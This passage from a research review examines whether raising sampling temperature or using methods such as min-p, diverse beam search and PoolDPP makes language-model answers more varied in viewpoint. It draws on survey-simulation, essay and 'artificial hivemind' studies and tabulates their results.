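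Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed these ratings and disputed the claim that min-p consistently did better. They found that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for temperature sampling with no cut-off. They then compared the quality and variety of min-p with those of both alternatives at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give high variety. After correction for the number of comparisons, min-p had a significant advantage in one of the 12 comparisons, for quality at temperature 3. None of the six comparisons of variety was significant.

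Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study of human ratings, which they say reinforces their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that at the settings where min-p came out ahead, every method scored lower than it could at other settings, so a user who wanted the best stories would have no reason to choose those settings.

The critics also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, covering nine models, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and with up to six cut-offs per method. They compared the best score each method reached after the same number of tries. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the test had used the wrong prompt format for most of the models. A second run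 with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two Gemma models.

The two sides partly address different questions. Someone committed to temperature 2 should probably use min-p, but someone who can choose a lower temperature can usually do as well with nucleus sampling. The revised version of the original paper still claims an improvement in both quality and variety, and cites other developers' tests, which found similar benefits at medium and high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* also reports good text at extreme temperatures.

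Readable text at temperature 2 matters for viewpoints only if its content differs from that of text at temperature 1, and the evidence for such a difference is thin. In their most relevant test, Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy on GSM8K against the spread of the correct solutions' embeddings. Across 20 settings for each sampling method, min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and spread than nucleus sampling. But correct solutions to a maths problem all reach the same answer, so the spread must come from the method of solution or the wording, and embeddings of maths solutions are very sensitive to wording.

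### Diverse beam search in practice

Vijayakumar and colleagues tested diverse beam search on small neural networks of the kind used before large language models. The networks wrote captions for photos and questions about them, and translated English sentences into French. For each photo or sentence, the search produced 20 outputs. The researchers counted the different four-word sequences in each list and scored the best output against human-written references. For captions and questions, the score measures whether the output mentions the same objects, attributes and relationships as the references. For translations, it measures overlap in word sequences.

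| Task | Different four-word runs, relative to ordinary beam search | Best score, ordinary | Best score, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO photos) | 2.4 times as many | 27.34 | 28.09 |
| Captions (PASCAL-50S photos) | 2.9 times as many | 8.74 | 9.29 |
| Questions about photos | 2.3 times as many | 26.74 | 27.94 |
| Translation | 1.7 times as many | 18.44 | 18.77 |

The number of different word sequences roughly doubled or tripled in the photo tasks, while the best scores rose by 2% to 6% across all four tasks. These increases can't be compared directly because the two measures use different scales. Still, a list that covered much more of what people notice in a photo should have contained a noticeably better match. In translation, the source sentence fixes the meaning, so most of the additional word sequences must be new phrasings. A competing method that penalises generic text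 did slightly better than diverse beam search in translation when the list had five or more outputs.

Human preferences suggest that diverse beam search helps more when there is more to say about a photo. Vijayakumar and colleagues showed people captions from standard and diverse beam search for 1,000 photos, and estimated how complex each photo was. For the simplest photos, people preferred the diverse captions 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a close-up of a cat, for example, the search can vary little except the wording. People preferred the diverse captions 70% of the time for photos of average complexity and 84% for the most complex, although only 110 photos were in that last group.

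*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tested the method on a modern chatbot model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which wrote ten continuations for each of 50 passages of web text. Quality was measured by the average log-probability the model gave to the complete texts, and semantic diversity by a score computed from embeddings. The diversity score is zero when all ten texts are completely dissimilar and becomes more negative as they become more alike.

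| Method | Quality | Semantic diversity | Different two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | −15.0 | −15.1 | 0.58 |
| Determinantal beam search | −161.8 | −5.2 | 0.87 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | 0.83 |

Diverse beam search produced by far the most probable text but the least variety in both meaning and wording. Even random sampling at fairly conservative settings produced more variety. Determinantal beam search produced more variety than sampling at temperature 0.6, but only by generating extremely improbable text.

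The comparison shows that diverse beam search at an ordinary setting stays close to the most likely text. On a question where a model favours one position, ten answers from such a search would probably all take that position. The comparison doesn't quite prove that diverse beam search is less efficient than sampling, because it tested only one configuration of the search, with ten groups and a penalty of 1.0, and did not include sampling at a temperature low enough to match the search's quality.

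### Choosing a varied set from a pool

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* proposes a different approach, called PoolDPP, which leaves the generation of each answer alone and concentrates on which answers to keep. DPP stands for determinantal point process, a way of giving probabilities to sets so that similar items rarely appear together. It is a form of negatively correlated sampling, since including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method works as follows:

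1. A model generates a pool of answers by ordinary sampling, typically 100 to 400 of them.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. The vector's direction represents the answer's content, and its length depends on how probable the answer is. A whole-answer temperature controls how much probability counts.
3. An algorithm selects a small set, such as ten answers, favouring sets whose vectors are long and point in different directions.

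For a set of two answers, the weight is:

weight = q(1) × q(2) × (1 − s²)

Here q is each answer's quality and s is the similarity between the two answers' embeddings. If two answers are equally probable and have a similarity of 0.9, their weight is 0.19 times the product of their qualities. With a similarity of 0.5, it is 0.75 times that product, so the algorithm is about four times as likely to choose the second pair. If the embedding placed the duty and liberty answers close together, PoolDPP would be unlikely to choose both.

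The algorithm can either draw a set at random according to these weights or build the highest-weighted set it can find, adding one answer at a time. The second version did best on the continuations of web text. Distance in the table is the average dissimilarity between answers, measured with an embedding model that was not used to select them.

| Method | Quality | Distance | Different two-word runs |
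|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | 0.445 | 0.83 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.0 | −82.2 | 0.538 | 0.93 |
| Clustering a pool and taking the most probable answer from each cluster | −39.8 | 0.551 | 0.90 |
| PoolDPP, highest-weighted set | −39.7 | 0.632 | 0.93 |

PoolDPP matched the quality of sampling at temperature 0.6 and produced answers that were further apart than those at temperature 1.0. Simple clustering also did better than raising the temperature, consistent with the 2019 finding about generating more candidates than needed and filtering them. Generating a pool of 400 answers took about 20 seconds on one high-end processor, and selecting ten of them took a few tenths of a second at most.

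Quality here means only the probability the model assigns to the text, which can be high even for bad text. The maths problems provide an independent check because their answers are right or wrong. On GSM8K, sets of ten solutions chosen by PoolDPP were much more varied than ordinary samples, but no more likely to include a correct one. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1.2 found a correct solution for 92.5% of problems, and PoolDPP for 91.5%. The share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68% to 50% when the selection gave the most weight to variety. On a harder set of 100 problems, PoolDPP raised the share with a correct solution from 73.5% to 77.7%.

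The researchers also compared pairs of solutions within each set to see what the additional variety consisted of. A program checked whether the final answers matched, and a language model judged whether solutions with the same answer used different reasoning.

| Share of pairs | Different final answers | Same answer, different reasoning | Different wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1.0 | 12% | 9% | 79% |
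| PoolDPP | 31% | 11% | 58% |

Nearly four in five pairs from ordinary sampling differed only in wording. That may be an overestimate, because the judge often missed differences in reasoning. In a test on 100 pairs whose arithmetic steps differed, it labeled the reasoning as different in only 13. PoolDPP more than doubled the share of pairs with different final answers, a more reliable comparison because it needed no judge. Each problem has one right answer, so every pair with different answers contains at least one mistake. The rows also use different sampling temperatures (1.0 and 1.2), which probably accounts for some of the increase.

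The embeddings explain part of this. The researchers edited each of several hundred solutions in two ways, once to change the final answer and once to change only the presentation, for example by replacing "So" with "Therefore" or renumbering a list. Changing the presentation moved the embedding further than changing the answer in about 95% of comparisons. Instructing the embedding model to represent the answer and the arithmetic reduced this to about 85%. If embeddings of opinions behave the same way, changing "should" to "should not" could move an answer's embedding less than paraphrasing the answer would.

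The task closest to a contested question used 100 data requests, each with two or three valid readings. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean employees whose managers work in New York, or employees in New York who have managers. People had written a database query for each reading. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct then generated pools of 200 queries at several temperatures, and the researchers ran each query to check whether it returned the right data for one of the readings.

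| Temperature | Readings found in 25 queries | Readings found in 200 queries | Pools of 200 with every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28% | 32% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 38% | 6.5% |
| 1.3 | 33% | 42% | 8.6% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 39% | 6.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.3 uncovered more readings. This is a gain in meaning, because rewording a query doesn't change the data it returns. But the gain was modest and began to reverse by 1.5. Even at the best temperature, more than nine in ten pools of 200 queries lacked at least one valid reading. Some of these readings were attempted but counted as missing because the query contained a programming error.

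When only three queries were selected, ordinary sampling covered 23.3% of the readings and PoolDPP covered 25.1%, but the share of correct queries was lower with PoolDPP, at 32.2% compared with 39.4%. PoolDPP can't select a reading that the model never produced. The same limit would apply to a rare stance. If a model opposes compulsory voting in one of every 1,000 answers, a pool of 400 answers has only about a 33% chance of containing any opposition.

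## Survey questions with fixed answers asked at different temperatures

With a multiple-choice question, no one has to judge whether two texts express the same view. A survey might ask whether having the army rule is a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way to govern a country, and the model must reply with the number of one option. Because the survey fixes the wording, two valid replies can differ only in the position they express. The format measures only stance, so the duty answer and the legitimacy answer would both count as "Yes".

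Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the replies, or read the probability of each option directly from the model. Either way, they compare the result with the spread of answers among people who took the same survey. The two methods should agree if the model answers immediately. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) points out that if the model writes anything before answering, temperature also affects that text, which affects the option probabilities.

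This design should work well for testing temperature, because one token usually determines the answer and a program can discard any reply that isn't one of the options. At the earlier odds of 98 to 2, temperature 2 would make the minority option about six times as common.

### Small changes in most studies

In an early test, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo yes-or-no questions about whether texts were hateful, abusive or offensive. They used 101 texts from each of three datasets and asked about each text ten times per temperature. The last three columns of the table give the average difference between the model's share of "yes" replies and the annotators' share.

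| Dataset | Texts with full human agreement | Temperature near 0 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Abuse in conversations | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Offensiveness in several domains | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Temperature 2 improved results most where people disagreed most and worsened them where people mostly agreed. This would be expected if it added disagreement whether or not people actually disagree. The differences are small, and another measure, cross-entropy, was worst at temperature 2 on all three datasets.

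Opinion surveys show a similarly weak effect. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, gave Phi-3, a small open-weight model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers social, religious and political attitudes in many countries. The model answered as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The researchers measured the variance of its answers on a scale where 0 means every answer is the same and 0.25 means half the answers are at each extreme.

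Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance from 0.068 to 0.078 and brought the answers slightly closer to the human ones. The model's answers still varied less than people's at every temperature, and invalid replies increased markedly. A version of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts from the same groups had a variance of 0.104 at temperature 0.6, so training made more difference than raising the temperature. However, its answers often varied more than people's, which overstates disagreement within a group.

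*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on a psychological questionnaire. Six models rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express emotions such as pride, guilt and friendliness in four everyday situations. They answered as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times per prompt. The study measured the spread of ratings as an effective number of answer categories, using the Vendi score's formula with the share of answers at each rating in place of the eigenvalues. The result is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six ratings are equally common. People scored 4.94 for the United States and 5.26 for both Mexico and Chile, while the models averaged 2.79, 3.30 and 3.23 respectively. The researchers then raised each model's temperature to the highest value they tried that gave usable answers.

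| Change in effective categories | New temperature | United States | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Could not be changed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Phi 4 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0 | 3.43 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The OpenAI model serves as an accidental control because it accepted only its default temperature, so its change of 0.14 for Chile presumably comes from repeating the test. DeepSeek's change of 0.13 is no larger, although both changes were statistically significant. The temperature increases may have been small for some open-weight models, whose defaults are often close to 1. But a separate test of Mistral at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 also found very little difference in the ratings. Higher temperatures mainly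 made the model ignore the answer format and add irrelevant text.

*B-score* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, using political questions and requests for random numbers at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.5. The answers varied somewhat more at higher temperatures, but the model's bias remained. Showing the model its own previous answers reduced the bias more than a high temperature did.

### Simulating a whole population

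Other studies give the model a different person's profile each time, so most of the variety should come from the profiles. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) used the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on attitudes to artificial intelligence. The study ran GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and averaged the answers into three scores from 1 to 4.

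For general attitudes, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 changed the standard deviation from 0.491 to 0.514 for GPT and from 0.767 to 0.771 for Grok. Gemini's stayed at 0.450. No average score moved by more than about 0.02 from its value at temperature 0.5. Individual simulated respondents changed their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out across the sample. Averaging several questions into one score also evens out some of the randomness in single answers, so this test would miss a moderate effect on individual questions.

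In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) studied 1,991 Chilean adults who had each chosen between pairs of policy proposals 20 times. They had nine open-weight models make the same choices, giving the models only each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. They then used the choices to place every real and simulated person on a two-dimensional map.

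Across all 27 combinations of model and temperature (0, 0.2 and 0.7), the variance in the simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 6.2% of the human variance. The simulated people's profiles contained little detail, which limits how much they can differ, and the models made each choice only once per setting. Still, no model came close to the human variance, even at a temperature of 0.7.

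### Where temperature had a large effect

Qwen is the clearest exception. With the American persona, it used fewer than two effective categories at its default setting, and raising the temperature added 3.43, which would put it close to the human figure of 4.94. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also scored each model on whether it reproduced nine patterns from the human study, such as Latin Americans expressing emotions more strongly overall. On this measure, which runs from −9 to 9, Qwen fell from 4 to 1 at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature can therefore make a model's answers about as varied as people's without making them vary in the same ways.

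Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, also found a large change across temperatures. The study simulated 85 people answering two questionnaires, one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans and the other on whether people get what they deserve. Among the real participants, the two scores correlated at 0.26. With one set of prompts, GPT-3.5 gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

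The variation with temperature may be mostly chance. The correlation falls, rises and falls again as temperature increases, and with 85 people the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11. Cummins also chose this example because the result at temperature 1 was the most accurate of all the configurations, so the results at other temperatures were likely to look worse. Random halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.24. At temperature 0, correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across configurations, so other choices, such as the model and the prompt, matter a great deal.

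The best case for temperature comes from *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted it to fit human data. The study measured the probability that models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 gave each answer to World Values Survey questions. The models responded as people from ten countries, with profiles based on real respondents' values. The models' answers varied much less than people's.

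Raising the temperature also pulls the average answer on an ordered scale towards the middle. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 to the four options on military rule, numbered from 1 ("very bad") to 4 ("very good"). The average answer is 1.26. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 0.57, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.06, and the average rises to 1.69. The simulated public becomes more favourable to military rule, although the model's data about public opinion has not changed.

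Abels and colleagues correct for this with an extra factor:

q(i) is proportional to p(i)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(i))

Here p(i) is the original probability of option i, r(i) is its number on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is set so that the average answer stays the same. T was chosen for each question using only the other questions. The spread of the corrected answers was much closer to the human spread, and the averages were no less accurate.

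This shows that flattening can produce a realistic amount of disagreement when guided by human data. But the correction adds little spread for some questions. In the army rule example, it would undo almost all of the flattening and return probabilities of about 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. It adds more spread when the model's answers cluster in the middle of the scale.

### Forced choices and option order

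A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it would write in free text. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) tested models on a popular online quiz that places people on two political axes. The models gave substantively different answers when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and when it did force them, their answers depended on how. They took different positions again in response to open-ended requests. Temperature could therefore affect a model's forced choices without affecting its free text, or the reverse.

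Different forms of forced-choice question can also produce different results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated part of their study but asked which of two nationalities would express an emotion more strongly, instead of requesting separate ratings. Most models moved towards the human pattern, in which Latin Americans are more expressive. Mistral and Qwen had matched that pattern in their ratings but now reversed it, with Qwen picking the Latin American in only 2.4% of comparisons.

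The order of the options also affects models' answers. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the two policy proposals in each pair, three models changed 16.6% to 31.2% of their choices. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the list of options moved Phi-3's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

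To balance out this bias, they reversed the list for half of the samples. This helps when estimating an average, but it can inflate the variance. If the two halves have averages 0.20 apart, pooling them adds 0.01 to the variance, which is as much as Phi-3's variance rose when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.0. Some of the apparent disagreement among simulated people may therefore come from the order of the list.

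### Noise or represented opinion

A flatter distribution at a higher temperature may mean that the model has learned that a substantial minority holds another view, which now appears more often, or only that the model has become less reliable at choosing an option. A single variance figure cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither can entropy. Pavlovic and Poesio note that entropy can match the human value even when the probabilities do not. For example, a model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time has the same entropy as a public that answers "yes" 10% of the time.

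Temperature doesn't change the order of tokens by probability, so a one-token answer that is third most likely under the model stays third at every temperature, even if it is the most common human answer. This limits how closely tuning the temperature can match the model's answers to a population's opinions.

Including questions with settled answers in the same format can help distinguish different viewpoints from random errors. If a higher temperature produces as many wrong answers about the capital of Australia as dissenting answers about compulsory voting, the dissent is probably noise. Jain and colleagues' results for GPT-4o at temperature 2 make such noise a real concern.

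If variation in a model's answers represents real disagreement, it should also be greatest on questions that divide people, whereas there is no reason to expect more random error on those questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) gives an example from simulated World Values Survey samples. These kept only about 24% of the human spread on average, but about 70% for attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, which the study describes as the country's one live moral divide.

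The most demanding test is whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model opposes compulsory voting in 10% of runs and compulsory jury service in 10%. If the dissent is independent noise, the model will oppose both in about 1% of runs. If it comes from a consistent objection to state compulsion, the model could oppose both in close to 10%.

This test requires asking both questions in the same conversation, since separate conversations with the same prompt produce independent answers. Some questions should also be worded so that the same outlook calls for "yes" on one and "no" on another. Otherwise a model that tends to repeat its last answer would appear to have a consistent outlook.

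Williams and colleagues' results suggest that more varied answers are not necessarily more consistent. The researchers compared how human and model answers to different questions rose and fell together across the ten groups. The version of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts gave more varied answers than the version given only a persona, but its correlations matched the human pattern even less closely (0.09 against 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match). Two random halves of the human data matched almost perfectly, at 0.999.

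## Open-ended answers to contested questions at different temperatures

When asked whether voting should be compulsory, a chatbot usually writes several paragraphs rather than choosing a numbered option. Free text shows a position and the reasons for it, but it is harder to score because one answer may make more than a dozen separate points.

Few researchers have let models answer contested questions freely while changing only the temperature. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) comes closest. Most other studies that vary temperature use lists, slogans, stories or casual conversation. The most detailed study of the sides taken and reasons given in long essays kept temperature fixed.

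### Twenty answers to each of 100 questions

Yao took 100 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that allow several reasonable positions. The questions cover subjects such as religion, gender politics, economic systems and the ethics of AI. Seven models answered each question 20 times in separate conversations. Five of the seven did so at both temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, with no top-p cut-off.

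A language model split every answer into individual opinions, meaning claims that someone could accept or reject. It left out plain facts, practical advice and empty hedges such as "It's complex". At temperature 0.7, DeepSeek's 20 answers to each question contained an average of 328 opinions in total. Yao checked 398 extracted opinions by hand and accepted 98.2% of them. The main score was the average embedding distance between all pairs of opinions on the same question.

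| Average distance between opinions | DeepSeek | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4.1 Fast | Qwen3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, question only | 0.598 | 0.629 | 0.535 | 0.626 | 0.607 |
| Change at temperature 1.0 | +0.0023 | +0.0014 | +0.0041 | +0.0009 | +0.0037 |
| Change with an instruction to consider diverse perspectives | +0.0075 | +0.0015 | +0.0010 | +0.0072 | +0.0125 |
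| Change with five personality descriptions | +0.0206 | +0.0385 | +0.0070 | +0.0100 | +0.0346 |
| Change with two follow-up questions | +0.0605 | +0.0437 | +0.0477 | +0.0551 | +0.0460 |
| Change with 20 occupations | +0.0682 | +0.0844 | +0.0410 | +0.0279 | +0.0764 |

In the occupation row, each answer had a one-sentence role, such as an elementary school teacher. The gain was 10 to 60 times that of the higher temperature, and about 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative, the personality descriptions. In the follow-up row, Yao asked the model twice what else it thought about the topic. The models could evidently produce a wider range of opinions at temperature 0.7 than they did when each answer began a new conversation.

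Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives did little in Yao's study, although asking for different views worked very well for Jain and colleagues. They asked for five responses together, so the model could make each one unlike the others. Yao gave the instruction separately in each conversation, where it could broaden every answer without making the answers differ from one another.

One question was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. DeepSeek's answers at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 opened with the same sentence, which attributed the discomfort to "a complex mix of socialization, unconscious bias, and personal insecurity". Both continued with the claim that boys learn to see masculinity as protecting, providing and being in charge. The main change was from "in charge" at 0.7 to "leader" at 1.0.

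Yao also directly compared DeepSeek's opinions at the two temperatures. About 25% of the categories of opinion at one temperature had no close match at the other. When Yao randomly split the opinions from temperature 0.7 into two halves, 29% of the categories in one half had no close match in the other, so changing the temperature made no more difference than chance. But each half contained half as many opinions, which makes matches harder to find, so this check could miss a small effect.

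The counts of opinion categories suggest that temperature had an effect. For every model except Llama, the count rose at temperature 1.0 on more questions than it fell. The results for Grok and Llama are harder to interpret because the number of opinions they gave also changed a good deal, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen gave almost exactly as many opinions at both temperatures. For Gemini, the share of questions on which the count rose was 56 percentage points higher than the share on which it fell. These comparisons show how often the count rose, not by how much, so "small but probably real" seems a fairer description of the effect than Yao's "negligible".

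An average distance can rule out opinions about new subjects better than it can rule out opposing opinions about the same subject. If 1% of the opinions at temperature 1.0 were new and lay 0.9 away from all the rest, which were typically 0.6 apart, the average would rise by about 0.006, more than it did for any of the five models. Opinions about entirely new subjects must therefore have been very rare. An opposing opinion about the same subject could easily go unnoticed, because ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together.

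The range from 0.7 to 1.0 is also narrow. Suppose again that one token determines the stance, and that at temperature 1.0 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 98% and "No" 2%. Twenty answers then have a 33% chance of including at least one "No". At 0.7, the probability of "No" falls to about 0.4%, and the chance of seeing it in 20 answers falls to 7%. At 2.0, that chance is 93%. A test that stops at 1.0 could therefore miss an effect that would be obvious at 2.0, provided the text was still readable.

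Some of the questions ask the model to argue one side, which leaves little room for it to switch sides at any temperature. One asks what is wrong with capitalism and why it is harmful. Another asks for an argument that it is wrong to accuse AI image generators of stealing art. A model that took the opposite view would be ignoring the request, so on questions like these Yao's test can measure only how much the reasons vary.

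The large gain from occupations may also overstate the change in viewpoints. A teacher talks about classrooms, and that detail may increase the embedding distance even if the opinion is the same. Yao asked 27 people to compare the range of viewpoints in pairs of answers, ignoring biographical detail unless it made a new point. They did not find that answers written from a full life story were broader than answers written from an occupation alone, although the average distances were slightly higher for most models. They were not asked to compare answers written with no role to answers written from an occupation, or answers generated at different temperatures.

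### Where a higher temperature adds more

Temperature looks much more useful when the answer is a list of names. Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, asked models for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. Each model answered each question ten times, giving about 30 names per question. The table shows how many of those names were different, averaged over six models. For comparison, the researchers did the same count for the first ten replies that people posted on the social network X.

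| Different names out of about 30 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.0 and a request for diverse perspectives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century figures | 4.3 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 25 |
| Television series | 5.7 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Cities | 5.2 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 27 |

Raising the temperature nearly doubled the number of names, and the researchers found no substantial increase in errors. The extra names are new content, since rewording an answer doesn't add a name. This fits the theory, because a few tokens determine each name. The kinds of people named changed less than the number. Women made up 17% of the nineteenth-century figures at temperature 0.3 and 21% at 1.0. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the questions was contested.

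*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* reports the widest test of temperature on free text, in which diversity kept rising as temperature increased from 0.2 to 2.0. The test used Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers started that reasoning with a short phrase in a chosen language, such as Hebrew or Norwegian, and made the model give its final answer in English. They sampled 15 answers to each request.

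Fifteen answers that each followed reasoning in a different language, at temperature 1.0, were about as diverse as 15 answers that followed English reasoning at the very high temperature of 2.0. On requests from NoveltyBench at temperature 0.6, about 4.3 of 15 answers were distinct with English reasoning, compared with about 6.6 with mixed languages.

The comparison across temperatures relies only on the share of answers that a classifier labels as not functionally equivalent to any earlier answer. This score does not capture stance. Two opposing answers about compulsory voting would probably count as distinct, but so might two answers in favour that gave different examples. A garbled answer could also count as distinct.

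In the same study, the researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, where a different answer is a different position. They measured the entropy of 15 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed the entropy by −1.0, +1.1 and +3.5 points for three sizes of Qwen3, and by +7.8 for a DeepSeek model. Mixing the languages of reasoning added 10.3 to 21.0 points. Temperature therefore did little to diversify values over a range close to Yao's. The researchers did not repeat the survey test at 2.0, where they had found gains for open-ended requests, so it is unclear whether those gains would extend to values.

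### Similarity under nucleus and min-p sampling

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for models' tendency to produce a narrower range of output than their training data contains. It found this narrowing in both text and code, and found it hard to reduce. The paper warned that the narrowing could suppress minority opinions, but that restoring the full range of the training data could bring back toxic material. It acknowledged that the choice of attributes to measure is subjective.

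For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and had models answer 100 of them 50 times each. The main results cover 25 models. At temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the average embedding similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 (where 1 means identical embeddings) in 79% of cases.

They described these settings as highly random because higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. But a top-p of 0.9 would already exclude "No" in the voting example. When they also tried temperature 2.0 with min-p sampling at a threshold of 0.1, the share above 0.8 fell to 61.2%. Similarity alone can't show whether this noticeable drop came from new ideas or new wording. Most of the requests were not political, and 58% of those in the full collection asked for creative content.

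Two answers can have a high similarity score even when their ideas differ, because answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, which brings their embeddings closer together. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of them probably do repeat ideas. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so it is hard to say how much of this repetition is unusual.

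Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this example. They asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors each at the same settings, and went beyond embeddings by having a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and there were 35 other comparisons, most of them very rare.

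The rare comparisons came largely from answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared as an answer's only metaphor. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Counting every viewpoint mentioned in the two-sided answer on compulsory voting would likewise overstate the variety of positions.

### More words and less meaning

Conversations between models separate vocabulary from meaning most clearly. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, three copies of a model conversed for 200 rounds with no set topic, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. The researchers embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and measured how far each block's embedding was from the first block's.

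| From temperature 0 to 2.0 | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | About 36 times as many | About 21 times as many |
| Distance from the start of the conversation | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 0.03 |
| Distance between separate conversations | 0.45 to 0.02 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

Much of the text at temperature 2.0 was a jumble of unrelated words, scraps of code and several languages. Long blocks of random words probably have similar embeddings, which would explain why the distances fell almost to zero. The drop therefore more likely reflects the text breaking down than the answers converging on one idea. No other temperature reliably improved on the standard setting of 0.9.

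Separate conversations still differed at temperature 0, where the models always take the most likely token. Each conversation started with different names and identifiers for the participants, and these small differences were enough to make the conversations diverge. Yao's occupations may work in a similar way, by changing the input instead of adding randomness during generation.

### Sides and reasons in long essays

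*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and models on 195 debates from a *New York Times* opinion series. The five models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them wrote at temperature 1.0 with top-p left unset, so the study can't show what a different decoding setting would do. But it does separate the side an essay takes from the reasons it gives.

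| Essays on 97 two-sided debates | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Strongly for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.7% | 43.1% | 7.2% | 76.1% |
| Models given only the question | 56.1% | 34.5% | 9.4% | 63.4% |

The models' totals look fairly balanced across all 97 debates combined. A model could produce these totals without ever changing sides on a question, by always supporting the proposition in some debates and always opposing it in the others. The labels are also approximate. A language model assigned them, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

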